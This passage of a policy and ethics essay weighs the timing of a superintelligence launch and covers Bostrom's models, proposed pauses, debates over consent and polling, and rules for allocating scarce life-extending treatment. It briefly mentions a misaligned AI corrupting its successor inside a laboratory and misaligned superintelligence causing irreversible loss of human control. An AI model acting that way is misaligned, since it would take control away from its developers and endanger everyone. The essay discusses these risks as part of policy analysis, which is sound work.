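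The main example starts with an AI that can do all software engineering and ends with one that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the deadline allows another 12. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30 months available, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

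Gan proposes that the laboratory work only on safety at first, then follow the development path it would have taken anyway. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's delay it can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. In the version that uses the spare computers this way, with safety research just productive enough for the plan to succeed, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a version with seven and a half months of safety work reduces that loss to 4.1%.

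At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a one-year delay would lead to about 25 deaths among 1,000 people, or eight at today's actual rate. Reducing the risk from 75% to 8%, as in Gan's model, would prevent 670 expected deaths if a catastrophe killed everyone. The number might be lower, since catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control, which some people could survive. Customers who go without AI for two years might also include drug developers, which would delay some treatments further. Even so, waiting would prevent far more deaths than it caused. This comparison depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

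### Testing the assumptions

Bostrom's results assume that everyone who survives the launch receives the longer life immediately. A commenter on Bostrom's post asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received it. In that case, average remaining life would grow by less than five hours, and almost any risk from launching would be too high. Bostrom leaves questions about who gains most, such as whether the leading country would benefit more than others, outside the paper's scope.

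The same formulas cover more moderate limits on access. If 60% of people get the treatment and the rest live as before, the now-or-never limit falls only from 97% to 95%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 50% grows by about two months. If only 3.57% get it, which was the COVID-19 vaccination rate in low-income countries after one year, the limit falls to 55% and the wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 15. But these averages hide the most important effect, which is that someone who will never get the treatment, and gains nothing else from the launch, loses by it at any level of risk.

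A delivery lag, by contrast, hardly changes the best launch date, because it follows the launch whenever that happens. But if everyone gets the treatment ten years after the launch, then at Bostrom's death rate about 22% of the people who survive the launch die before the treatment reaches them. Shortening the lag would save a great many lives without adding any risk.

The death rate matters more than most of the paper's refinements. The timing rule depends on how many people die in the year under consideration. If we use today's rate of about 0.8% instead of Bostrom's 2.5%, the best wait when the risk starts at 50% doubles to about 19 years, and people launch when the risk is 6% instead of 19%. The true answer is somewhere between, since the death rate of a fixed group rises as it ages, but for the next decade or so the paper greatly overstates the harm of waiting.

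Some readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and suggested that a million or a billion years would favor immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary but said that even a billion years would not have that effect in the fuller models. In the basic timing formula, too, replacing 1,400 years with an unlimited lifespan shortens the 9.4-year wait by only about three months. Lowering the figure has a much larger effect. If people could expect 60 years after the launch instead of 1,400, the best wait would be about 19.5 years.

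The models also treat the launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds. Bostrom expects the same reasoning to apply to gradual deployment, which is plausible if the danger comes mainly from one irreversible step. But if each stage brings its own benefits and warnings, people can learn from one before deciding on the next, and looking for a single launch date is a mistake. Another commenter considered the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false one, because more limited AI could also bring large benefits.

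The model also leaves out catastrophes that people survive. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But a critic of the paper argued that whoever controls the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall from 97% to 49%.

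The assumption that nothing else will extend life much is harder to judge. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related deaths by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. One reader complained that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. This omission matters because a good chance of a breakthrough would favour waiting to find out.

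In reply to similar comments, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), would justify a later launch. But longevity research has been slow, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics even though current methods may already work. Waiting also leaves more time for nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If AI just short of AGI can speed up longevity research, Bostrom sees that as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. Anti-ageing drugs need long trials, so a rapid breakthrough is unlikely. Assuming there won't be one is reasonable for a wait of ten years but weak for a wait of fifty.

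### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

The pause in the best-known current proposal is much shorter than most of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He combines this wait with outside testing and a government power to block risky training. According to Gan, Amodei argues more broadly that slowing the growth of AI's capabilities could give safety research another year or two.

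Amodei's wait is about as long as one of the most common pauses in Bostrom's phased model, 3.6 months. Bostrom's pause happens once, between building AGI and deploying it fully, whereas Amodei's would apply whenever a much stronger model was ready and would restrict its use in AI research. That restriction could guard against a danger that Bostrom's pause would miss, because a misaligned system might corrupt its successor inside the laboratory long before any public launch, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

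At the rate of progress that Bostrom assumes just after AGI arrives, waiting 60 days would reduce a 20% risk to about 16%, and waiting 90 days would reduce it to about 15%. Among 1,000 people, the 90-day wait would prevent about 50 expected deaths, while two to six people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Even if safety research were five times slower than assumed, the wait would still prevent more deaths than would occur during it.

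A single 90-day wait is therefore easy to defend if the risk is anywhere near 20%, but harder if the risk is already small. At 1%, it would prevent between two and three expected deaths per 1,000 people, which is about the number who would die during the wait at today's death rate. Four such waits would use up the year of delay that Gan's deadline allows, and a country that feared losing its lead might refuse a fifth just as the models were becoming most dangerous.

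## Deciding whether people may be exposed to the risk for the sake of the gains

The launch models can show that people alive today would live longer on average if someone launched a superintelligence with a 19% risk of killing everyone, but not that anyone has the right to launch it. Two people who accept every number in those models can still disagree about whose lives count and who gets to decide.

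### What delay costs if future lives count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost to delay. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the roughly 10^13 stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If 10 billion people could live around each star, 10^23 people would be alive at any one time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the civilisation ran human-like minds on computers powered by those stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

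Bostrom concluded from these numbers that, on the impersonal view, safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay people could realistically cause would last decades at most. If the civilisation would flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. The calculation values a happy life in the far future as much as one today, though Bostrom thinks the conclusion would still hold if future lives were discounted somewhat.

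On the person-affecting view, the answer was much less clear. If nobody alive today will see that future, each person alive today would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this a very large disaster but of the same order as poverty and disease, so a person with limited time and money might do more good by working on those. But if there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today could live for an extraordinarily long time, they have far more to lose from extinction. They also have a strong reason to hurry, since a cure for ageing can't help anyone who dies before it arrives. Bostrom said a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying before the cure arrives, but he did not try to calculate the balance until the launch models of 2026.

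### The case for going faster

Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, thinks the impersonal case for delay relies on an unstated premise. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the galaxy empty, but a misaligned AI that did so might build a civilisation full of minds that enjoy their existence. Utilitarians are supposed to count well-being wherever it occurs, so they should count the loss as only the difference in value between a human future and an AI one. To favour delay, they must also assume that AIs would feel nothing, that AIs would produce less well-being than humans, or that the human species matters for its own sake. Barnett suspects that most supporters of delay rely on the last assumption without admitting it. He accepts that a consistent utilitarian case for delay is possible, but has seen little evidence offered for the premises it would need.

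Critics reply that we know more about our descendants than about AIs. We share most of our values with our grandchildren through biology and upbringing, but have little reason to expect a machine that has just killed everyone to share them. Barnett answers that developers train AI systems on human writing, so those systems wouldn't be completely unfamiliar to us either.

His objection also has less effect on the 10-million-year figure than it seems. Even if an AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one, removing a percentage point of risk would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. The impersonal case for delay fails only if the two futures are worth almost exactly the same in expectation, or if the AI one is better. Barnett defends something close to this by saying that we are equally ignorant in both directions, but ignorance is weak support for such a strong claim.

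Barnett's positive case for speed depends on people alive now. A view that gives full weight to 10^23 possible people makes the eight billion real ones almost irrelevant, and he would reject such a view even if he thought AI was more dangerous. In one of his examples, AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. The pause would therefore trade 680 million lives, or 8.3% of today's population, for a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing everyone.

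The comparison assumes that AI medicine would prevent all of those deaths. One per cent of humanity is about 82 million people, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if AI medicine prevented fewer than 12% of those deaths. A slow rollout doesn't strengthen the case for the pause, because the pause delays the whole rollout. Twelve per cent is not a high threshold for a technology that its supporters expect to end most disease. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise the threshold, since a catastrophe kills children as well as the old.

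The weaker assumption is that ten years of safety research would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. If AI medicine prevented all deaths, a pause would need to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year to break even, and by less if the medicine prevented fewer deaths. Barnett acknowledges that his case depends on the risk being low, for example below 15%. But how quickly the risk falls matters more, as it does in the timing rule.

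### Accepting that caution costs lives

The journalist Kelsey Piper agrees with much of this but still wants developers to slow down. About 150,000 people die every day, and five million families a year lose a child under five. Tens of thousands of scientists now work on such problems, and Piper thinks AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions, all better than the best humans. Piper's grandparents are in their nineties, and faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few more years. But a catastrophe would leave no chance of recovery, and Piper considers the risk too high while so little is known about building these systems safely. One reader, who had thought about the question during their wife's final illness, also favored caution.

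Piper's argument would justify waiting forever unless the deaths during a delay are weighed against the lives it could save. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year of delay would mean at most 55 million more deaths, about 0.7% of humanity. If that year reduced the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average. Going slower is therefore easy to defend while safety research reduces the risk that quickly. Once progress stalls, anyone who wants to keep waiting has to appeal to future generations or to the rights of people who never agreed to the risk.

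In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that haste would save the sick. They expect a superintelligence built in a rush to kill everyone, including the patients it was supposed to cure. They compare the gamble to jumping off a cliff because living at high altitude is uncomfortable. Bostrom reversed their slogan, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing will kill us anyway.

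Whether launching a superintelligence would help the sick depends on how likely it is to kill everyone. If the risk is 99%, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a launch offers a patient almost nothing. If it is 20%, a launch now might give a patient with a year to live a good chance of rescue, while a launch in ten years would come too late. Yudkowsky objects to people who think a superintelligence would probably kill everyone and want to build it anyway. He grants that someone who doesn't believe in the danger has a different disagreement with him.

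His second argument, which holds even if doom isn't certain, is that researchers can pursue gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI tools limited to medicine without building anything smarter than people. (He also recommends preserving the brains of those who die in the meantime.) The evidence on drug development supports this argument, because a cancer drug designed by a superintelligence would probably have to go through the same long trials as one from a good design tool.

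Narrow tools can still be dangerous. A model that handled viral genomes as fluently as chatbots handle English could help someone design a pandemic virus. Narrow tools may also be too weak for the largest gains. Nearly all the extra years in Bostrom's models come from stopping ageing, and nobody knows whether specialised tools could do that within the lifetime of people who are now 70. A cancer patient therefore loses less by relying on narrow tools than a healthy pensioner who hopes to live for centuries does.

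### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding at the time whether to release GPT-5.

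Häggström sees three differences between the cases: nobody knows the odds for a new AI model, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk for permission. He thinks each is a reason for Altman to be more careful than the driver. That is right about the unknown odds and the missing permission, but less clear about the stakes, because the possible benefits are larger too. A 1% chance of losing 40 years shortens each passenger's expected life by about five months, which would be ridiculous to accept for a gain of five minutes but could be reasonable for a cure for a fatal disease.

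A closer comparison would include a passenger who is having a heart attack. Jumping the bridge might save that person's life, but the other passengers would only run the risk, so the sick passenger's agreement would not be enough. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery has no equivalent of these other passengers, because a surgeon who operates on a willing patient endangers nobody else. A launch would endanger everyone, including healthy people and those who had refused.

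Since no activity is free of risk, some level of risk must be low enough to accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a great many for a single product. He is reluctant to decide by this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström doesn't disclose his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

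He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. So people who agree to a risk need to know whether it covers a single release or a whole programme of releases.

### Whose consent, and how much of it

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. Häggström recognizes that an individual right to refuse can't work for a technology that affects everyone, because one person could stop any large project. The philosopher Hansson has pointed out that a weaker rule isn't really informed consent, since some people can't opt out. Häggström instead asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

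Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a response to the launch models, sets a more specific condition, that a "solid majority" of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He is angry that Bostrom's 2026 paper doesn't mention consent, and finds the omission elitist. He also objects that the models count only people alive today, and that they measure those people's well-being but leave out most of what they want. His own concern for future generations, for instance, isn't counted. He rejects as paternalistic the argument that such preferences can be overridden because people would choose the gamble if they understood their own interests.

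Some of this criticism is unfair. Häggström calls the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but Bostrom's 2003 paper had already explained why someone who counted only existing people might favour speed. The complaint about consent is much stronger, because we can't use average lifespan to decide whether a company may risk the lives of people who said no.

But Häggström's own standard is hard to apply. The world has no election in which all eight billion people could vote. In practice, the voters or governments of one or two countries would decide for everyone else. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote, and neither could people not yet born. Even if everyone could vote, a two-thirds majority could leave a third of people facing the risk against their will.

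The size of the majority matters less than what happens if neither side reaches it. If 55% of people want to launch, a rule requiring two-thirds to launch would stop the launch, while a rule requiring two-thirds to pause would let it go ahead. Anyone who proposes a supermajority has to say which course should be the default, and that brings back the original disagreement about whether waiting or launching needs to be justified.

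Barnett would say that waiting needs a justification. He thinks a government that forbids companies to develop the AI that would cure patients harms those patients, just as a gunman would harm a patient by forcing a surgeon to stop operating. His critics think the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to a treatment that doesn't exist yet. A patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused a cancer, for example, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure.

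The comparison with the retired scientist works for a company that decides not to build something, but less well for a ban, which stops people who are willing to build it. However, drug regulators already use the force of law to keep promising treatments off the market until trials are finished, and some patients die in the meantime without being asked for permission. Most people accept this because the rules come from elected governments, apply to everyone and can change. A pause on AI should meet the same standard, with a stated reason and a date on which legislators have to renew it.

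Launching transformative AI should require more public approval than pausing it. Voters can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, which comes too late for those who died waiting but helps everyone else. An extinction caused by a launch would be irreversible. A pause also needs public approval because it leaves people to die, but that doesn't mean it needs as much as a launch.

### Who runs the risk and who gains

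Even in a fair vote, voters would have very different prospects. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and 20 years of research would reduce that to 5%. According to American actuarial tables for 2019, a 25-year-old man has about a 4% chance of dying before 45. He has an 80% chance of surviving a launch today and about a 91% chance of surviving both the wait and a later launch, so he should prefer to wait. An 85-year-old has almost no chance of living another 20 years and might prefer to launch today.

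Place of birth matters as much as age. Someone in a country where the treatment won't arrive for decades faces the same danger as a rich patient but gets little in return, while the company's shareholders and staff stand to make money as well as live longer. A majority of people who expect to benefit has a weak claim to speak for those who don't. Its claim would be stronger if everyone exposed to the risk had an enforceable right to a share of the gains.

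AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73% of American voters aged 65 and over are more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. If people judged AI only by what it might do for their own health, the old should instead be the most eager to speed it up. Older voters may doubt that the cures would come in time, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren. The question was about AI in general, so their answers may also just reflect a dislike of chatbots.

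### What the polls asked

In polls on superintelligence, most respondents want developers to wait. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, summarises one such poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives the descriptions that respondents read. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll on extinction. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, presents an Australian survey by University of Queensland researchers, whose questions are the closest to the real choice.

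| Poll | Who answered | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | The same | Whether "ending disease, aging, and death" is a good reason to develop it | 58% yes |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | The same | Whether possible human extinction is a good reason not to | 66% yes |
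| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Developers should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they have shown that they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Noetel, 2025 | 933 Australians | Delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support |
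| Noetel, 2025 | The same | Accepting a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and add 20 years to lifespans | Half refuse |

The 82% is the least informative result, because the statement doesn't mention anyone who might die while companies work on control, so respondents could agree without giving anything up. Bryson Gillette's respondents did consider medicine, but they rated benefits and risks separately. Since 58% and 66% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have accepted both reasons, and nobody asked them which was stronger.

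Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered, so a campaigner could quote a high or a low figure as the public's view. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

Many of these opinions are probably not firm either. According to The Argument, a quarter of voters think extinction from AI is likely but don't put AI among their two most important issues, which suggests that for many people the danger is still theoretical. Häggström wants consent from voters who understand the issue, and these answers don't amount to that.

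Noetel's survey is better because it specifies a delay and a probability. Half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk, which partly supports Häggström's guess that ordinary people would find Bostrom's gambles absurd. But the other half did not refuse, and the offer was 20 extra years rather than a thousand. The 80% who would wait ten years didn't thereby agree to a launch at a 0.5% risk. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and a 0.5% risk is about 150,000 times the risk of dying on a commercial flight, which is about one in 30 million.

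As Noetel describes it, the question about delay also leaves out the people who would die while waiting. Reducing the risk from 5% to 0.5% saves an average of 45 people in every 1,000. At the death rate in Barnett's example, about 83 in every 1,000 die over ten years, so the delay saves lives on balance only if AI medicine would have prevented fewer than 54% of those deaths. Respondents who assumed that AI would cure very little were effectively answering a different question from those who assumed it would cure everything.

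A better survey would tell respondents both that a ten-year delay would reduce the chance of everyone dying from, for example, 5% to 0.5%, and that 20 in every 1,000 people would die during those years of diseases AI could have cured. Other groups would see the same question with 40 or 80 deaths, so that researchers could find the point at which most people stop supporting the delay. Researchers would also need to survey people in countries that expect to receive the medicine late. The United States and Australia together have less than a twentieth of the world's population, so no result from them could show that a majority of humanity had agreed.

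## Choosing who comes first when a life-extending treatment is scarce

Even if everyone agreed on when to launch, the first batch of a treatment that adds decades to life would almost certainly be too small for everyone who wanted it. Doctors already face this problem with donated organs and vaccines during epidemics, so philosophers and health economists have worked out rival rules in some detail for deciding who comes first. The rules differ mainly in how they treat age, which matters a great deal if the treatment slows ageing.

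### One dose and three patients

Suppose a clinic has a single dose of a drug that cures a fatal disease and repairs some of the damage of ageing. Three patients need it:

| Patient's age | Age at death without the dose | Age at death with it | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| 75 | 76 | 136 | 60 |

The 75-year-old gains most because a drug that repairs the damage of ageing should help people with a lot of that damage most. Ordinary medicine usually benefits the young more.

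Some of the rules use a "fair innings", a cricket term that here means a reasonable share of life. The philosopher Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, set that share at 70 years for the sake of argument. The economist Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, turned the idea into a scale that gives more weight to a year of life if it goes to someone whose whole life would otherwise be short or unhealthy. Bostrom describes a related view, the "full cup", on which years beyond about 70 add little value to a life.

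| Rule | Who gets the dose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most years gained | The 75-year-old | Gains 60 years |
| Fewest years remaining | The 75-year-old | Has one year left |
| Fewest years lived | The 10-year-old | Has had 10 years |
| Shortest total life | The 20-year-old | Would die at 25 |
| Harris's fair innings | The 10- or 20-year-old, by coin toss | Neither has reached 70 |
| Williams's fair innings | Any of the three | Depends on how much extra a short life counts |
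| Full cup | The 20-year-old | Gains 45 years before age 70, against 40 for the 10-year-old and none for the 75-year-old |

### The case for each rule, and where it goes wrong

Giving a scarce drug to whoever would gain the most years from it maximises the total years of life gained, but takes no account of how those years are shared out. Harris compares a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month with another that gives 1,000 people ten more years. The first produces 121,000 months and the second 120,000, so the rule favours the first, though hardly anyone would choose it. Many health services also adjust the years for quality, which disadvantages disabled patients because a year lived with a disability counts for less.

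Hospitals often treat the patient with the fewest years remaining first, for example when allocating donated hearts and livers. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel reject this rule. A patient who is healthier today may be just as ill next year, when no organ is left. The rule also rewards doctors who exaggerate how ill their patients are, as some transplant centres have done.

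These objections are strongest when the shortage is permanent, as it is with organs, but factories can make more of a drug. If the clinic in the example received another dose every two years, it could treat the 75-year-old now and the other two later, and all three would live. If it started with anyone else, the 75-year-old would die. While production is growing, treating those closest to death first may therefore save the most people. Persad and colleagues accept that this rule makes sense in a temporary shortage, but warn that the patients who wait may never be treated. A clinic should follow the rule only if it can rely on the next delivery, and after a catastrophe it might not be able to.

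Many people favour treating the youngest patient first when the ages are far apart. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, cites a survey in which 94% of respondents would save a 5-year-old before a 70-year-old, and 80% would save a 35-year-old before a 60-year-old. But when the patients were 2 and 8 years old, 54% gave no answer and only 8% found the choice easy. Applied strictly, a youngest-first rule puts newborns ahead of everyone else and lets tiny age differences decide who lives. Harris gives the example of a burning lecture theatre full of students in their twenties, and asks whether rescuers should save the youngest first.

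The shortest-total-life rule gives the dose to the patient who would die youngest without it. A strict version would choose the 20-year-old even if the drug added only a month to that patient's life and 50 years to the 10-year-old's. Prioritarians avoid this result because they weigh the size of the benefit as well as how badly off the recipient is.

Harris came to the fair innings argument reluctantly. He first held that everyone who wants to live values "the rest of our lives" equally, however long that turns out to be, so a dying 70-year-old and a healthy 17-year-old suffer the same injustice if others let them die. On that view, the clinic should draw lots among all three patients. But Harris also saw something unfair in an old person getting another decade at the expense of someone who had barely started life. Under the fair innings argument, everyone below 70 has an equal claim, and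 years after 70 are a bonus that others may withhold if they can't save everyone.

It is hard to stop the threshold for a fair innings from falling. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can say that 40 years looks like a fair innings to her, and a 20-year-old can say the same of her 30 years. One reply is that neither patient has had enough time, just as a runner who needs seven minutes to run a mile has no fairer a chance with four minutes than with three. Harris thinks this is only partly right, because people value the distance they cover in life as well as finishing the course. He would use the rule only where any reasonable person could see that one patient was nearing old age and the other wasn't.

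Few official guidelines go even that far. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, found that intensive-care doctors in Australia and New Zealand used life stages to choose between patients with similar clinical priority, and that guidelines in Canada and Pakistan made similar suggestions. Guidelines in Belgium and Spain explicitly rejected the idea.

Williams's version has no sharp cutoff at 70. Tsuchiya (2000), in *QALYs and ageism*, explains that the weights depend on how much total health a society would give up to make lifespans more equal. In a simple version, the clinic multiplies each patient's gain by 70 divided by the age at which the patient would otherwise die. The 20-year-old then scores 126, the 10-year-old 117 and the 75-year-old 55. If the clinic uses the square root of that weight instead, the 10-year-old comes first, with 76 to the 20-year-old's 75. Without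 weights, the 75-year-old comes first. Anyone who proposes this rule therefore has to say how strong the weights should be, and the public would have to accept the answer.

Davies objects more broadly to placing the old last, arguing that age is a poor guide to how good a life someone has had. Writing at 34, Davies points out that some people of 70 have had worse lives than Davies had already had, often because of poverty or discrimination. Williams's version can partly allow for this, since it counts health as well as years and gives more weight to people from groups with worse prospects. Davies thinks priority for children is easier to defend, because anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst off.

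The full cup view concerns how much extra years are worth, whereas the fair innings view concerns who is entitled to them. *Premature Death as a Normative Concept* quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who suggests that eighty good years are enough for anyone. Bostrom thinks such views confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If the 75-year-old in the example would spend the next 60 years in good health among friends, it is hard to see why those years should be worth so little.

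He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. It doesn't show that they have as strong a claim to a scarce dose as a child does, because someone can value life highly and still have had more than a fair share of it.

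### Testing Bostrom's two patients

Bostrom uses a simpler case to choose between the rules. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, and there is only one dose of the treatment. Each will die at 30 without it and at 50 with it. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. He thinks their claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's is stronger. He concludes that counting years already lived is a mistake, and that people drawn to it probably care about total lifespan.

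Bostrom's case separates years already lived from total lifespan, because the patient who misses out will die at the same age whichever one it is. If both would instead die tomorrow without treatment, the 10-year-old would have the shorter life, and most people would probably save the child. Years already lived seem to matter when death is close because they are then almost the same as total lifespan. When the two differ, as in Bostrom's case, total lifespan seems the better measure.

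But the case can't show whether total lifespan matters more than years remaining, since Bostrom allows that the 20-year-old may have the stronger claim. A better test would compare a 20-year-old who will die at 30 with a 75-year-old who will die at 80, because the 75-year-old has fewer years left but the 20-year-old will have the shorter life. The survey answers suggest that most people would save the 20-year-old.

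Real patients would also differ in ways that Bostrom rules out. A 10-year-old with 20 years to live has more time for another dose to arrive or for researchers to find a different cure. Readers who favour the 20-year-old may be thinking of this even though there is only one dose in the case. Doctors can also forecast the next ten years more reliably than the next 20.

### Whole lives or the present moment

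These rules reflect a disagreement about what fairness should compare. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers 2018) traces one answer, that it should compare whole lives, to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and John Rawls. On their view, it isn't unjust for the young to have less than the old if everyone gets an equal share over a lifetime. Dennis McKerlie objected that this can excuse terrible inequality at a given moment, for example when old people die for lack of care that a rich society could easily provide. He would give priority to whoever is badly off now, whatever the effect on lifetime totals.

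The choice matters most around the date when a treatment arrives. Suppose a drug will reach a town in March, but its makers can spare one experimental dose in February, when a 40-year-old and a 90-year-old are both about to die. The 40-year-old has a much stronger claim if we compare their whole lives, but their claims are about equal if we consider only their condition in February.

Suppose a 60-year-old dies in February, and a neighbour of the same age gets the drug in March and lives to 120. Someone who wants whole lives to be equal in length has a reason to regret the neighbour's treatment, because it widens the gap between the two lives by 60 years. Wagland points out that the same reasoning could even support killing people who outlive their share. Prioritarianism avoids both conclusions because it doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself. On this view, the neighbour's extra years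 are good, though they would have been better if they had gone to someone with a shorter life.

Meijers describes several compromises. Norman Daniels asks how people would spread resources over their own lives if they didn't know their present age. They would probably devote more to reaching a normal old age than to extending it. Others would guarantee everyone a decent minimum at every age. When a treatment is scarce, it is sensible to compare whole lives when deciding who gets extra decades, but to look at present need when relieving pain. A 90-year-old who comes last for the drug should still get morphine according to how much pain they are in.

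### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues doubt that any single rule is enough. They combine five of the eight they examine: favour the young, consider how long each patient would live with treatment, save the most lives, draw lots between similar patients and, in a public health emergency, give priority to people whose work saves others. They exclude first come, first served because it favours people who are rich, well informed and able to travel. They would reward past service only in rare cases, such as living organ donors.

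The system is meant to let as many people as possible live a complete life. It gives the best chance of treatment to people between about 15 and 40, and a lower chance to small children and old people. In the example, the dose would probably go to the 20-year-old, who is in the favoured age group and would live to 70.

Placing adolescents ahead of babies is the most disputed part. Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar called it unfair to children and complained that the system gives no clear answer in hard cases. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) reply in *Standing By Our Principles* that adolescents have had years of care and education and have begun to make plans, all of which is lost if they die. Priority depends on the care that everyone of that age should have received, so a poor teenager ranks as high as a rich one.

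They also work through their critics' cases. If one 18-year-old could live to 70 and two others could not have complete lives even with treatment, the organs should go to the first. A baby who would live to 80 comes before a 20-year-old who would gain only five years. But they only lean towards treating one 20-year-old who would gain four years over two 55-year-olds who would gain two years each, and would accept a lottery. Kerstein and Bognar's own formula is more precise, but it would save 80 people for a week rather than two people for 30 years. These examples support using judgment, but they show how much the system leaves to the person applying it.

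Persad and colleagues deny that the system is ageist, because everyone who is 65 today was once 25 and would have had priority then. This argument is much weaker for a new treatment than for organ transplants, because no anti-ageing drug existed when today's 75-year-olds were 25. Tsuchiya notes that Daniels's similar approach works only if the rules stay the same throughout people's lives. The first old people to be given low priority would never have had priority when they were young, so a fair scheme might start with weak age preferences and strengthen them over several decades.

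### Dividing doses between countries

A supply agency has to divide a scarce treatment among countries before clinics can decide which patients get it. For COVID-19 vaccines, the World Health Organization favoured giving each country doses in proportion to its population. In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) proposed the Fair Priority Model instead, arguing that countries with equal populations may need very different amounts.

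Scientific American's *How to Decide Who Should Get a COVID-19 Vaccine First* describes three phases for distributing vaccines among countries. The first aims to prevent early deaths by sending doses where they would save the most "standard expected years of life lost". This measure compares the age at which people die with a single global life expectancy, so a country doesn't get fewer doses because its people usually die young. The second phase also aims to reduce economic and social harm. The third gives priority to countries where the virus is spreading fastest, until every country has enough doses to stop transmission.

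Harris (2020), in *Combatting Covid-19*, criticized the model for counting years of life instead of people. He now argued that every death is premature if the person wanted to live and others could have prevented it, and that nobody has the authority to decide what a fair share of life is. He proposed making enough vaccine for everyone as quickly as possible and protecting the people in most danger in the meantime.

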